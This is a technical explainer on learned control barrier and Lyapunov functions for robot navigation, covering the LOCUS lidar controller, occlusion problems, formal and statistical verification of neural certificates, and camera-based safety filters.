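Suppose a barrier function of the state is negative, meaning unsafe, at every position inside a crate in the middle of a room. If someone pushes the crate a metre to the left, the function is still negative where the crate used to be, so the controller avoids empty floor and may hit the crate. A barrier function of the lidar scan avoids this problem because the scan changes when the crate moves, and a point 5 cm away means danger in any room.

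The lidar in LOCUS sends out evenly spaced beams and reports where each one first hits something, as a point in coordinates centred on the robot. Write o(x) for the scan at state x, and call a scan unsafe if any point lies within a chosen distance d_c. In the sign convention used here (the original has the opposite one), h is a barrier function on observations if, for some α with 0 ≤ α < 1:

- h(o) ≥ 0 for every safe scan, and h(o) ≤ 0 for every unsafe one.
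- At every state x, some action u gives h(o(f(x, u))) ≥ α h(o(x)).

The conditions for a Lyapunov function V stay the same, but V now takes the distance and direction to the goal as its input.

This changes the mathematics very little. In any one room, h(o(x)) is an ordinary barrier function of the state, so the earlier induction still works. Dawson and colleagues call the extension trivial in some ways. The practical gain is that the same h can be used in many rooms, because it depends on the room only through o.

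The function h = 0 meets both conditions as written and proves nothing. The training procedure rules it out by requiring h ≥ ε on safe scans and h ≤ −ε on unsafe ones, for a small positive ε. Every scan without a collision must then have a positive h, which makes the first condition harder to meet. The car doing 20 m/s one metre behind a stopped vehicle has a safe scan but will crash, so no function could meet the conditions for that car. A single scan also does not contain the car's speed. The robot in LOCUS is easier to handle because its model lets the controller set the forward speed and turning rate directly. If zero is a permitted speed, the robot can stop within one step from any safe scan.

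### The two modes

In goal-seeking mode, the controller looks for the smallest action that satisfies both inequalities, V(next) ≤ β V(now) and h(next) ≥ α h(now). It cannot use the quadratic program described earlier because, as the survey by Dawson and colleagues explains, the robot's motion is linear in the action but the resulting scan is not. LOCUS therefore tries a grid of actions and gives each a penalty: 0.01 times the size of the action, plus any violation of the Lyapunov inequality, plus 1,000 times any violation of the barrier inequality. With 20 values for each action variable, two variables give 400 candidates. An arm with seven joints would need more than a billion, so the method suits machines with few controls.

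If no action satisfies the barrier inequality, the controller can detect this at once and switch to a fail-safe mode. If some actions satisfy it but none satisfies both inequalities, the robot is stuck, and the controller switches to exploratory mode. It stores the two functions' current values as h₀ and V₀.

In exploratory mode, the controller ignores the Lyapunov inequality. It picks at random, with a slight bias toward faster motion, from the actions that satisfy the barrier inequality and keep h within a narrow band around h₀. The robot therefore wanders along a level set of h, which usually means staying at a roughly constant distance from whatever blocked its way. Dawson and colleagues compare this to solving a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

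The controller returns to goal-seeking when V falls below βV₀. In a simplified example without the learned parts, V is the squared distance to the goal, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus d_c, β = 0.99, α = 0.9, and the goal is behind a wide wall. At 4 m from the goal, V is 16 and must fall to 15.84, so the robot has to get 2 cm closer in the next step. The barrier inequality lets h fall by at most a tenth per step, so once h is below 20 cm, the robot can no longer approach the wall by 2 cm in one step and gets stuck. It then moves along the wall until it reaches a point 2 cm closer to the goal than where it got stuck.

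The stored V₀ provides the memory that the previous section showed to be necessary. Without it, the robot could move a metre along the wall and then slide straight back, because the Lyapunov inequality would be feasible again.

### Predicting the next scan

Both modes need h(next) for each candidate action before the robot has moved, so the controller must predict the next scan. It does this by moving the points of the last one. If the robot drives 10 cm forward and then turns 10° to the left, a point that was 2 m straight ahead will be 1.9 m away and 10° to the right. In general, an action u moves the robot by some shift and rotation T_u, and the prediction for each lidar point is

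oᵢ(next) = T_u⁻¹ oᵢ(now).

The same formula updates the position of the goal. For a wheeled robot whose displacement depends only on the action, the formula requires no state estimate, but other robots need one to compute T_u.

The prediction can be wrong in two ways. If a beam hits nothing, the sensor reports a point at its maximum range, say 5 m. After the robot drives 10 cm toward that point, the controller predicts it at 4.9 m, but the real reading will still be 5 m. This error makes the controller slightly too cautious. The prediction also omits any surface that comes into view during the step, which can make the controller not cautious enough.

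Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees no longer strictly apply when the controller uses approximate predictions. They suggest adding a margin to both inequalities, which helps if the prediction error stays below the margin.

### The networks and their training

A scan is a set of points, and listing them in a different order should not change h. The encoder takes care of this. One small network, with two hidden layers of 48 units, turns each point separately into 48 numbers. For each of these 48 features, the encoder then keeps only the largest value over all points, and a maximum does not depend on order. A second network of the same size turns the result e(o) into a single number, h_σ. The barrier function is

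h(o) = minᵢ ‖oᵢ‖ − d_c − h_σ(e(o)).

The first two terms give the amount by which the distance to the nearest lidar point exceeds the permitted minimum, which is a sensible first guess. The learned term corrects that guess so that the barrier inequality can hold.

The Lyapunov function has a similar form. With ρ for the distance to the goal and φ for its bearing,

V = ρ² + (1 − cos φ)/2 + V_ω(ρ, sin φ, cos φ),

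where V_ω is another network with two hidden layers of 48 units. The hand-written part would not be enough. Suppose the robot can only drive forwards and the goal is 10 m directly behind it, so that the hand-written part is 101. Turning on the spot can remove at most 1 of that, which is less than 1%, so β = 0.99 is already out of reach. The learned term has to reward turning round. However, nothing in the formula forces V to be zero at the goal or positive elsewhere.

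For training, Dawson and colleagues sampled states uniformly, simulated the scan at each one, and minimised the average of

100 · max(0, ε − h(oᵢ)) at safe states,

100 · max(0, ε + h(oᵢ)) at unsafe states, and

L_g(oᵢ) at all states.

The first two terms push h to the correct side of zero. L_g is the lowest cost that the goal-seeking search can achieve at that state, with violations of the inequalities counted as penalties. L_g only requires that some action satisfies the inequalities, whereas earlier methods often trained a certificate to hold for one controller. This leaves the choice of action open when the robot enters a different room. The dataset had 10,000 points, with a tenth reserved for validation, and training took 72 passes through the data. Another penalty kept the networks' outputs or weights from growing large.

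Afterwards, the team sampled 100,000 states and, for each one, found an action that satisfied the barrier inequality, though they say this is not a formal proof.

### The safety proof and the arrival proof

The safety proof assumes that h is a valid barrier function, that the prediction of the next scan is exact, and that the controller picks an action that satisfies the barrier inequality in both modes. Switching does not complicate the proof, because both modes use the same h and the robot's state does not jump at a switch, so h has the same value just before and just after it. The proof also holds if a new obstacle arrives, as long as h is still non-negative when it does.

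Proving that the robot reaches its goal is harder. While the robot is in goal-seeking mode, V shrinks by a factor of at least β at each step, because the controller leaves that mode as soon as this becomes impossible. The proof must also show that every exploration ends.

The proof uses an imaginary robot that ignores obstacles. Starting where the real robot got stuck, it follows V downhill, straight through the obstacle. If the goal is not inside the obstacle, the imaginary robot must eventually come out the far side and cross the level set h = h₀ again, and by then V is below βV₀. The controller would return to goal-seeking at that point, and a random walk that visits the whole level set will eventually find it. Each exploration therefore ends with V at most β times its starting value, so the values of V over the joined goal-seeking periods shrink geometrically to zero.

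Besides valid certificates, this argument requires that a safe path to the goal exists, that the robot is controllable (its actions can steer it between any two states), that the level sets of h are closed curves, and that the random walk covers the level set.

The premise about closed curves is too weak for the argument. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is in a walled room, with the goal 4 m away behind one wall and a door 70 cm wide in the opposite wall. If d_c is 20 cm, the robot can pass safely through the middle of the doorway, where the nearest obstacle is 35 cm away and h is 15 cm. But the robot got stuck with h between 18 and 20 cm, so if the exploration band extends 1 cm either side of that value, the robot is not allowed into the doorway. The level set consists of two closed curves, one inside the room and one outside it. The imaginary robot comes out on the outer curve,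 while the real one keeps circling on the inner curve. The real robot never reaches the goal, even though a safe path exists and every curve is closed. The proof requires the place where V has fallen far enough to be on the same curve as the robot.

Controllability is not quite enough for coverage either. A vehicle with a wide turning circle may be able to reach any position in an empty car park but unable to stay within a narrow band through a tight corner.

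Even where the walk does eventually cover the curve, it can take a long time. Suppose the curve is 10 m long and the robot moves 2 cm per step, forwards or backwards with equal odds. Visiting the whole curve then takes about 125,000 steps on average, or three and a half hours at ten steps a second. A robot that mostly keeps its heading will be far quicker, but the theorem gives no time limit. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) replaces random wandering with frontier-based exploration, in which the robot plans a path to the edge of the area it has explored. It then drives to the farthest point of that path within a safe region computed from the sensed obstacle points. This method requires the robot to remember where it has been.

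### An obstacle behind the corner

The definition of h requires that for every state, some action works. But the controller has to choose its action based on the scan, and the same scan can come from different states or different rooms.

For example, a robot that cannot stop might drive down a corridor that ends in a T-junction. A crate stands just round the left corner in one building and just round the right corner in another. The crate is hidden in both, so the two scans are identical and h has the same value, say 1. If the robot turns away from the crate, it finds open floor and h stays at 1, but if it turns towards the crate, the crate comes into view too late to avoid and h becomes −1.

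The barrier condition holds in both buildings, because turning right works in the first and turning left works in the second. Yet any rule that assigns one action to this scan crashes in one of the buildings. The definition has its quantifiers in the wrong order for a controller with only a scan:

- The definition: for every state there is an action that satisfies the inequality.
- What the controller needs: for every scan there is one action that satisfies the inequality in every state and room that could have produced the scan.

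In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) use the second order. Their condition requires a single action that works for all states consistent with the measurement, and they tested the method on colour camera images in a driving simulator. But they assume that a measurement, if necessary a short sequence of images, determines the state, and that their estimate of the state has a known maximum error. The states they have to allow for are therefore all close together, which excludes the example of the two buildings.

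*Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that in many safety-critical systems one measurement does not determine the state. It proposes designing the controller together with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from measurements over time. An observer can recover a speed that no single scan contains, but it would not help at the T-junction, because no earlier scan showed the crate either.

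For LOCUS, the problem is smaller than the example suggests if obstacles stand still and the robot can stop. Stopping at the junction is safe in both buildings. A hidden obstacle can never be the nearest one, because whatever hides it is nearer. So with enough beams, the shortest reading is the true distance to the nearest obstacle in the room, and driving a distance s can reduce it by at most s. If h were the shortest reading minus d_c, any step no longer than (1 − α)h would satisfy the inequality in every room that fits the scan. With h = 50 cm and α = 0.9, the robot could safely drive 5 cm in any direction.

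The actual h also contains the learned term, which depends on the whole scan. When the robot rounds a corner and a dozen new points appear, that term can change abruptly even if all the points are far away. The predicted scan does not contain them, and neither the definition nor the training limits the change. The scan can also miss an obstacle as thin as a chair leg, because with 32 beams, neighbouring beams are about 20 cm apart at one metre. Dawson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no obstacle has parts thinner than the gap between beams.

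One way to restore the right order is to treat everything unseen as an obstacle. *Incremental Composition of Learned Control Barrier Functions in Unknown Environments* (2024) does this for a vehicle that uses lidar and moves at a fixed speed. It adds positions from beyond the sensed safe region to the list of unsafe ones, then computes the headings from which the vehicle can avoid every position on the list. At the T-junction, both side passages would count as blocked. The vehicle would have to turn round in the part of the corridor it had already scanned, or stay out of the corridor if it was too narrow to turn in.

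Moving obstacles are harder to handle, because a hidden one can emerge and become the nearest. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a safety filter that assumes a top speed for hidden obstacles. The filter enlarges each region the robot cannot see by the distance an obstacle could travel, plus a collision margin. At a top speed of 1 m/s, the region grows by 2 m over a two-second prediction. The filter then simulates a backup manoeuvre and allows only actions that keep this manoeuvre clear of all the enlarged regions. The same manoeuvre must therefore work for every hidden obstacle that could exist given what the robot has observed.

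Kim and colleagues prove that the backup action always satisfies the filter's constraints, so the filter always has an action it can allow. This requires each new observation to leave the robot in a state from which the backup still works. In simulation, a wheeled robot using their method reached its goal safely in 86% of 100 trials among 30 moving obstacles. A robot with limited acceleration did so in 70% of trials among 50 obstacles. Every controller in these trials received the exact position and velocity of each visible obstacle, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on raw scans. In a test with two real wheeled robots and a wall, a standard filter reacted only when the other robot came into view, and the robots collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area beforehand and reached its goal.

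### Experiments with LOCUS

Dawson and colleagues trained LOCUS in one simulated environment with 8 randomly placed obstacles and tested it in 500 random environments without further training. The robot reached its goal within 10 seconds in 93.2% of trials and never collided. Some failures came from obstacles that blocked access to the goal.

The main competitor was model-predictive control, which found a convex region of visible free space, planned a path through it, drove for a tenth of a second and planned again. It was safe in 99.6% of trials and reached the goal in 90.4%. Its safety result differed from that of LOCUS by two trials out of 500. The difference in computing time was much clearer, since LOCUS took 18 ms per decision and model-predictive control took 102 ms. All controllers had to decide every 100 ms, so model-predictive control was slightly too slow for real time on that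 computer.

Two learned baselines did worse on safety and on reaching the goal. One was a single network trained by reinforcement learning to map the same inputs to actions, with rewards for reaching the goal and a large penalty for collisions. In the paper's example, it stayed safe but could not steer precisely enough to get through a gap. The other was trained in the same way as LOCUS, but its barrier function was a network that took the state as input and had no hand-written distance terms. It had learned where the obstacles were in the training environment, and it drove into them when they were elsewhere. The comparison supports defining the barrier function on the scan, but it does not show how much the learned part of h contributed, because the hand-written terms alone respond when an obstacle moves.

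The team also ran LOCUS on a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot with a rotating laser scanner. They reduced each scan to 32 points and estimated the distance and direction to the goal from the robot's own motion. The controller made ten decisions a second but received only five new scans, so it reused old ones. The robot escaped from a trap formed by the obstacles, avoided another obstacle thrown into its path, and reached the goal. The TurtleBot's standard software, which builds a map and plans on it, got stuck when the new obstacle appeared, and recovered after turning on the spot to rebuild the map. The demonstration consisted of a few filmed runs, and the paper gives no failure rate for the real robot.

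### Noise, prediction and the step to images

The theory behind LOCUS does not model sensor noise, so the proof does not explain why the TurtleBot worked despite small errors and false detections in its scans. Part of the reason may be that h uses the shortest reading. A false detection nearby makes h too small, and random noise does the same on average when several beams have similar lengths. Both errors make the robot more cautious, whereas a missed detection can make h too large and the robot less cautious.

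In their survey, Dawson and colleagues recommend using a monitor when a certificate hasn't been fully verified. The monitor checks whether the certificate's value changes as the inequality requires, and triggers a fail-safe mode if it doesn't. With a scan-based barrier function, the monitor would detect an unexpected obstacle one step after it came into view, which is soon enough for a robot that can stop immediately.

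Chauhan and Garg (2026) argue in *BarrierFormer* that one scan is not enough to judge safety, because the robot may be heading for an obstacle beyond the sensor's range. Their network receives the last 12 observations, each with a lidar scan and the robot's state, together with the actions in between. During training, it predicts six steps ahead and must satisfy the barrier inequality at each step. A separate optimiser computes the smallest corrections that would achieve this, and the network learns to imitate the first one. Unlike LOCUS, *BarrierFormer* labels an observation as safe only if the next 32 steps were free of collisions, so a state in which a crash is already certain no longer counts as safe.

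Once trained, the network outputs an action in about 5 microseconds, while model-predictive control took 3 to 9 milliseconds in the same tests. But unlike LOCUS, it does not search at run time for an action that satisfies the inequality, so the safety of each action depends on how well the training worked. In 96 simulated trials each, a car-like vehicle avoided collisions in 97.9% and a small drone in 94.8%. Chauhan and Garg state that the controller's action must be admissible at every state in the safe set, a requirement that the T-junction violates. Their predicted scans contain only obstacles that the robot has already encountered, so they also miss a crate behind a corner.

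All of these predictions rely on lidar measuring the distance to each point, which lets the controller calculate where that point will appear after the robot moves. A camera pixel has a colour and a direction but no distance, and how far it shifts in the next image depends on the distance to the surface. Dawson and colleagues say that LOCUS does not extend easily to cameras because images are difficult to predict.

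## How a learned certificate is checked

The safety proof for LOCUS assumes that h is a valid barrier function. But h was trained on 10,000 sampled states, and training only pushes the inequalities towards holding at those samples. For a small system with known equations, software can then prove that the inequalities hold at every state. For a larger system, engineers can usually only test many states and calculate how common violations could still be.

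### What a low training loss leaves open

Take a robot that drives straight at a wall and can stop within one step, so that h can simply be the gap d, from 0 to 2 m. A small neural network decides how far the robot moves in each step:

s(d) = ReLU(d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1)

ReLU(y), a standard building block of neural networks, equals y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore stands still at gaps below 0.5 m, takes longer steps as the gap grows, and never moves more than 0.5 m at once. With α = 0.4, the barrier inequality d − s(d) ≥ 0.4d becomes

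F(d) = 0.6d − ReLU(d − 0.5) + ReLU(d − 1) ≥ 0.

Suppose the training samples are the gaps from 0 to 2 m in steps of 0.1 m. F is non-negative at all 21 of them, so the training loss, which counts only violations at the samples, is zero. Three more neurons can add a narrow spike to s that is 1.5 m high at d = 1.45 m and falls to zero at 1.42 and 1.48 m. The loss is still zero. A robot that starts 2 m from the wall moves to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m and stops there. A robot that starts at 1.95 m moves to 1.45 m, takes a step of 2 m and hits the wall.

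Training rarely produces a certificate this spiky, but the loss doesn't rule it out. A low but nonzero loss is weaker evidence than zero loss, because the loss is an average. With 10,000 samples, a loss of 0.0001 could come from a single violation of size 1. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues treat even zero loss as only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

The margin method of Lindemann and colleagues covers the states between samples, but the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 grid points per variable, this robot, which has one state variable, needs 20 points, while a system with eight needs 25.6 billion.

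### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, train a small network as the barrier function and then pass it to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. The formula describes a failure. With the sign used here, the solver looks for a state x that meets any of these conditions:

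- x is a possible starting state and h(x) < 0.
- x is unsafe and h(x) ≥ 0.
- h(x) = 0 and h is falling.

The certificate is valid if the solver proves that no state violates any of its three conditions. If the solver finds a state that does, the program adds it to the training data and retrains the network. The last condition takes by far the most computing time, so the solver checks the other two first. A single counterexample provides little information, so the program samples points around it and moves each one to where the violation is worse.

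The loop needed little data. In a benchmark where an aircraft avoids an obstacle, it started from 500 samples and finished in about 20 seconds. An earlier method, which sampled the whole space evenly and verified only at the end, used about two million samples and took almost an hour to train.

dReal, one of the two solvers that Peruffo and colleagues used, accepts sines and exponentials but works to a small tolerance, so it may report a counterexample that narrowly fails to be one, which leads to an extra round of training. But when dReal reports that there is no counterexample, the result is a proof. The loop of training and checking may never finish.

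The same paper shows why an independent check matters even for methods that look exact. A standard optimisation package produced barrier candidates for five of the eight benchmarks. The solver used to check them confirmed one, refuted another, and reached its 60-second time limit on the other three.

One benchmark was a hybrid system with different dynamics on either side of a line. Its single barrier function took eight rounds and 15.5 seconds of solver time, while the other two-variable models needed a few hundredths of a second. Solver time also rose with the number of state variables, from 0.17 seconds with four to 1.3 with six and 75 with eight. The barriers in these larger models were very simple, since their networks had two neurons and no curvature, which makes the surface h = 0 flat. In the models with six and eight variables, the unsafe set as printed lies entirely outside the state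 space that the paper defines, so the timings are more informative than the safety results.

### One proof, step by step

A newer method computes a guaranteed lower bound on F over a whole box of states. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds everywhere in the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply the leading program of this kind to controllers. The example of the robot and its wall, without the spike, is small enough to compute the bound by hand over the box 0 ≤ d ≤ 2.

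The crudest way to bound F is to bound its three terms separately. In this box, 0.6d is at least 0, the first ReLU is at most 1.5 and the second is at least 0, so F ≥ −1.5. This bound is too loose to verify the certificate because the terms do not reach those extremes at the same d.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of d by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. If the input y of a ReLU runs from l < 0 to u > 0, then

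ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

and ReLU(y) also lies above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The first ReLU has an input between −0.5 and 1.5, so it is at most 0.75d. With slope 0 for the second, F ≥ 0.6d − 0.75d = −0.15d, which is −0.3 at d = 2. The best possible slope, 0.15, raises the bound to −0.15. This is much closer, but still inconclusive.

The program now splits the box in the middle and treats each half separately:

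- For 0 ≤ d ≤ 1, the second ReLU is exactly 0. The input of the first runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so it is at most 0.5d, and F ≥ 0.6d − 0.5d = 0.1d ≥ 0.
- For 1 ≤ d ≤ 2, both ReLUs simply pass on their inputs, so F = 0.6d − 0.5 ≥ 0.1.

That completes the proof for every gap from 0 to 2 m. The repeated splitting, called branch and bound, works because straight lines fit a function better over a smaller box. With the spike in place, splitting would never produce a proof around d = 1.45. The program also searches for counterexamples, first over the whole box and then inside the smaller ones, where they are easier to find. If it reaches its time limit without a proof or a counterexample, it reports the result as unknown.

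At d = 0 the bound is zero. A program that checks for a strict inequality can never verify such a point, so engineers allow a tiny tolerance or leave out a small region. Lyapunov functions have this problem at the goal, where V cannot decrease any further. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) deals with it partly by changing the splitting rule so that the program tends to cut boxes at the goal.

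### From one inequality to a whole certificate

The program accepts only boxes, but the set where h ≥ 0 can have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite each condition so that it can be checked at every x in a surrounding box. For a barrier function, either h(x) < 0 or the barrier inequality must hold. For a Lyapunov function, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases by the required factor and the next state stays in the box. If this holds throughout the box, the system converges to the goal from every state in the box with V < ρ, and a search over ρ finds the largest such region. A switching condition takes the same form, requiring that either the machine cannot switch modes at x or the new mode's function is at least σ times the old one.

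If no controller is fixed in advance, the program has to show that some action satisfies the certificate's conditions at each state. In continuous time, when the action enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a polygon or its equivalent in higher dimensions, the program only needs to check the actions at the corners of that shape.

Controllers that act on sensor outputs have to be checked over a box with more dimensions. If a car has an observer that estimates d and v, what happens next depends on the true values and both estimates, so the box has four dimensions instead of the two needed for the state alone. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* uses the same program for these controllers as for those with access to the full state. Li and colleagues similarly treat a disturbance as an extra input with its own limits.

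In 2022, Dawson and colleagues reported certificate proofs for networks of 16 to 30 neurons, and a limit of roughly 200 neurons for the more advanced tools of one common type. LOCUS was already much larger. It applies its first network separately to each of 32 lidar points, so one evaluation of h involves 3,168 ReLUs, and checking the barrier inequality requires evaluating h twice. Bound propagation scales much better to large networks, because one pass through the network takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

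A large number of inputs is harder to handle. Halving a box once along every axis gives 256 boxes for eight variables, about 65,000 for sixteen and about a billion for thirty. To reduce the number of boxes, the program splits only along the axis that affects the bound most, which helps when a few variables dominate. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still describes solver-based methods as computationally intractable for complex systems with many dimensions.

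### Why raw pixels defeat these methods

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is small by current standards, has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 inputs. Halving the box once along each input would give 2^12,288 smaller boxes, a number with 3,700 digits.

The box is the wrong set to check, even with better splitting, because nearly every point in it is coloured noise that no camera on a road will record. A network that behaves well on road images may do anything on noise, so the program would return a noise image as a counterexample. The counterexample would be valid, but the engineer would learn nothing about the car from it. Excluding such images requires a description of the images the camera can produce, which is the function g in o = g(x, e), and nobody has a formula for g.

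The verification program supports the convolutional layers that vision networks use, so it can often bound a network's output over a small box around one photograph, in which every pixel can change by a shade or two. But when the car moves forward by a metre, pixels along the edges of objects change by far more. The barrier inequality also depends on the next image, which is in a different box.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the number of inputs. Some verify the controller together with a model of the camera, so the inputs are again a few state variables. Others, including Lutkus and colleagues, prove properties of an encoder's latents and then work out what those properties imply for the real system.

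### Sampling, and what 100,000 clean samples are worth

The statistical alternative doesn't require looking inside a network. Once the certificate is fixed, the checker draws N states independently from some distribution and counts how many violate the certificate's inequality. If a fraction p of that distribution violates it, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very nearly 3/N. So if none of the N samples violates the inequality, p is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence.

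Dawson and colleagues checked LOCUS this way. They sampled 100,000 states and, for each one, found an action that satisfied the barrier inequality. The upper bound on the share of violating states is therefore about 3 in 100,000.

Each trial of LOCUS lasted up to 10 seconds, with ten decisions a second, so it had at most 100 steps. The chance of a violation during a trial is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is 100 × 0.00003, or 0.3%. This bound holds even if the steps are not independent, but it requires the robot's state at every step to follow the same distribution as the samples, and a controller does nothing to ensure that. LOCUS steers the robot toward its goal until an obstacle stops it, then along the obstacle's outline, whereas the samples were spread over the whole state space.

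Suppose the robot spends half its time in a region that contains 1% of the sampled states. Its share of time there is 50 times the region's share of the samples, so the bound for a whole trial rises from 0.3% to 15%. If the robot always passes through the same small patch of violating states, the true figure could be 100%.

For the 500 simulated trials without a collision, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the chance of a collision per trial. This is twice the 0.3% figure, but it is hard to call it the weaker result, because the controller was running and the trials measured actual collisions. The bound applies only to new rooms from the same random generator.

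Dawson and colleagues report this check for the barrier inequality but not for the Lyapunov inequality. The samples are therefore evidence about safety, but not about whether the robot reaches its goal.

### A bound that uses the training data

The calculation above requires samples that were not used to train the certificate. Training has already removed violations on its own data, so counting them there would underestimate how often they occur elsewhere. Bounds from statistical learning theory correct for this by adding a term that grows with the flexibility of the network.

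Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, do so for groups of robots that each observe the states of their neighbours. They treat a whole trajectory as one sample. Its score y is the smallest margin by which the barrier conditions hold anywhere along it, so y ≤ 0 means that the trajectory has no margin left or violates a condition. Suppose training achieves y ≥ γ on all z training trajectories of each robot. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance ε that a new trajectory has y ≤ 0 then satisfies, for every one of the N robots,

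ε ≤ μ (log³z / γ²) R² + μ log(N log(4b/γ)/δ) / z.

Here b is the largest possible size of y, and μ is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate functions can fit random plus and minus signs. A more flexible network has a larger R and needs more data.

The formula is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for certifying a particular robot. Even under the generous assumptions that μ = 1 and R = 1/√z, and with the margin of 0.01 that Qin and colleagues used, the first term is about 150 for 100,000 trajectories. A bound on a probability is useful only if it is below 1, and bringing this term below 1 takes roughly 100 million trajectories. Dawson and colleagues also note in their survey that such bounds tend to be conservative.

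The theorem requires that the training trajectories be independent and that new trajectories come from the same distribution. These conditions are hard to meet because training changes the controller, which determines the trajectories. Qin and colleagues alternate between collecting data under the current controller and retraining it. They expect the mismatch between the training and new distributions to become negligible once this process settles, but leave a proof to future work.

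The theorem does not cover their most striking experiment, in which a controller trained with 8 drones was tested with 1,024 in a simulated maze. The safety rate was 97.4%, or 99.6% with a correction to the controller's actions at run time. These results are good for so many drones, but the learned conditions clearly did not hold everywhere.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids both the complexity term and the unknown constant. Take n held-out runs of the finished controller and give each a score, such as its worst violation of the barrier inequality. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where

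k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

the brackets mean rounding up, and k must not exceed n. Then a new run has a score above q with probability at most δ.

The proof assumes that the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands above the k-th place with probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. Ties can only lower this probability.

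With 500 held-out runs and δ = 1%, q is the 496th smallest score. If q shows no violation, a new run violates the inequality with a probability of at most 1%. The lowest bound that 500 runs can support is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.6% from the sampling formula, because the conformal probability is an average over all the sets of held-out runs that the designer might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. The sampling formula accounts for this possibility by adding a confidence level.

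Independent runs from one fixed procedure are exchangeable, but successive states within a run generally are not, because each depends on the one before. Scoring whole runs is therefore safer than scoring individual states. Exchangeability can also fail if the designer uses q to widen the safety margin, because the robot then drives differently and the old runs no longer represent the new ones. Moving the robot to a new place can cause the same problem.

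### Can a system tolerate small violations?

None of these statistical results rules out a few bad states. Dawson and colleagues say such states may not matter, and cite almost-Lyapunov theory, which covers functions that fail to decrease on a small part of the state space.

The idea resembles the dwell-time argument for switching. Suppose V falls by 1% per step at good states and rises by at most 2% per step in a bad patch, and the robot never spends more than five steps in such a patch. V can then grow by at most about 10% in each patch, and ten good steps are enough to undo that. If the robot always has more than ten good steps between patches, V shrinks over time.

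For this to work, the system must have no resting point inside a bad patch, or it could stay there forever. The patches must also be small compared with how fast the system moves through them, and V must fall fast enough elsewhere. Even then, the system is only guaranteed to end up near the goal.

A sampling bound supplies none of these facts. Ignoring the robot's heading, 3 in 100,000 of the floor in a 10 by 10 m room is 30 square centimetres. That area could be a square with 5.5 cm sides, which a robot moving 2 cm per step crosses in about three steps, or a strip 3 m long and 1 mm wide, which the robot could in principle follow for 150 steps. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues describe the use of this theory for learned certificates as preliminary.

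Lutkus and colleagues use "almost" for a different condition, in which V may exceed its target at any state, but by no more than a fixed amount η. In discrete time, the condition is V(next) ≤ βV(now) + η, and V then settles at or below η/(1 − β). With β = 0.99 and η = 0.01, that level is 1. A program that computes bounds can establish η for a whole box of states, but samples alone cannot.

A brief violation of the barrier condition is harmless only if h stays non-negative throughout. If h can fall by at most 2 cm per step and the robot may spend five steps in a region where the condition is violated, it has to enter that region with h at 10 cm or more. Violations close to h = 0 are therefore the dangerous ones, because the robot has little margin there, and samples spread evenly over the state space may include very few such points.

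## Models that predict what the camera will see

Nobody has a formula for the camera map o = g(x, e), which turns the state x and the surroundings e into an image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can model the wide range of images a real system might encounter. Researchers therefore build an approximate camera map, ĝ, from pictures or geometry and use it in their calculations.

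A safety filter with a barrier function on images needs ĝ because it has to check, for each candidate action u, whether

h(g(f(x, u), e)) ≥ α h(g(x, e)).

The camera supplies the image on the right-hand side, and ĝ has to predict the one on the left.

A closed-loop proof needs more because it has to cover every starting state in some region. The controller π is fixed and turns images into actions, so xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(g(xₖ, e))). The proof therefore requires bounds on all the images the camera could return anywhere in the region, and these bounds must be computed again for the region the machine can reach one step later.

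Whether the camera model ĝ is used in a filter or in a proof, the result applies to the real machine only if ĝ accounts for the images the real camera returns. A filter's predicted image has to be close to the one that arrives, and the set of images in a proof has to include every image the camera can return.

### Rendering the image after each action

In *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Tong, Dawson and Fan built a filter of this kind for a simulated robot with an RGB-D camera, which records the colour and distance at each pixel. They modelled the scene with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and density of any point in space. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and combines the network's outputs along it. Once the network has been fitted to pictures of a scene, the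 program can render the scene from new viewpoints.

At each control step the filter does the following:

1. It uses the newest image to update the NeRF and the estimate of the robot's position.
2. It calculates where the proposed action would take the robot.
3. It renders the depth image from there and evaluates h.
4. If the inequality fails, it draws random actions around the proposal, renders their images in parallel batches of ten, and looks for a safe action close to the proposal.

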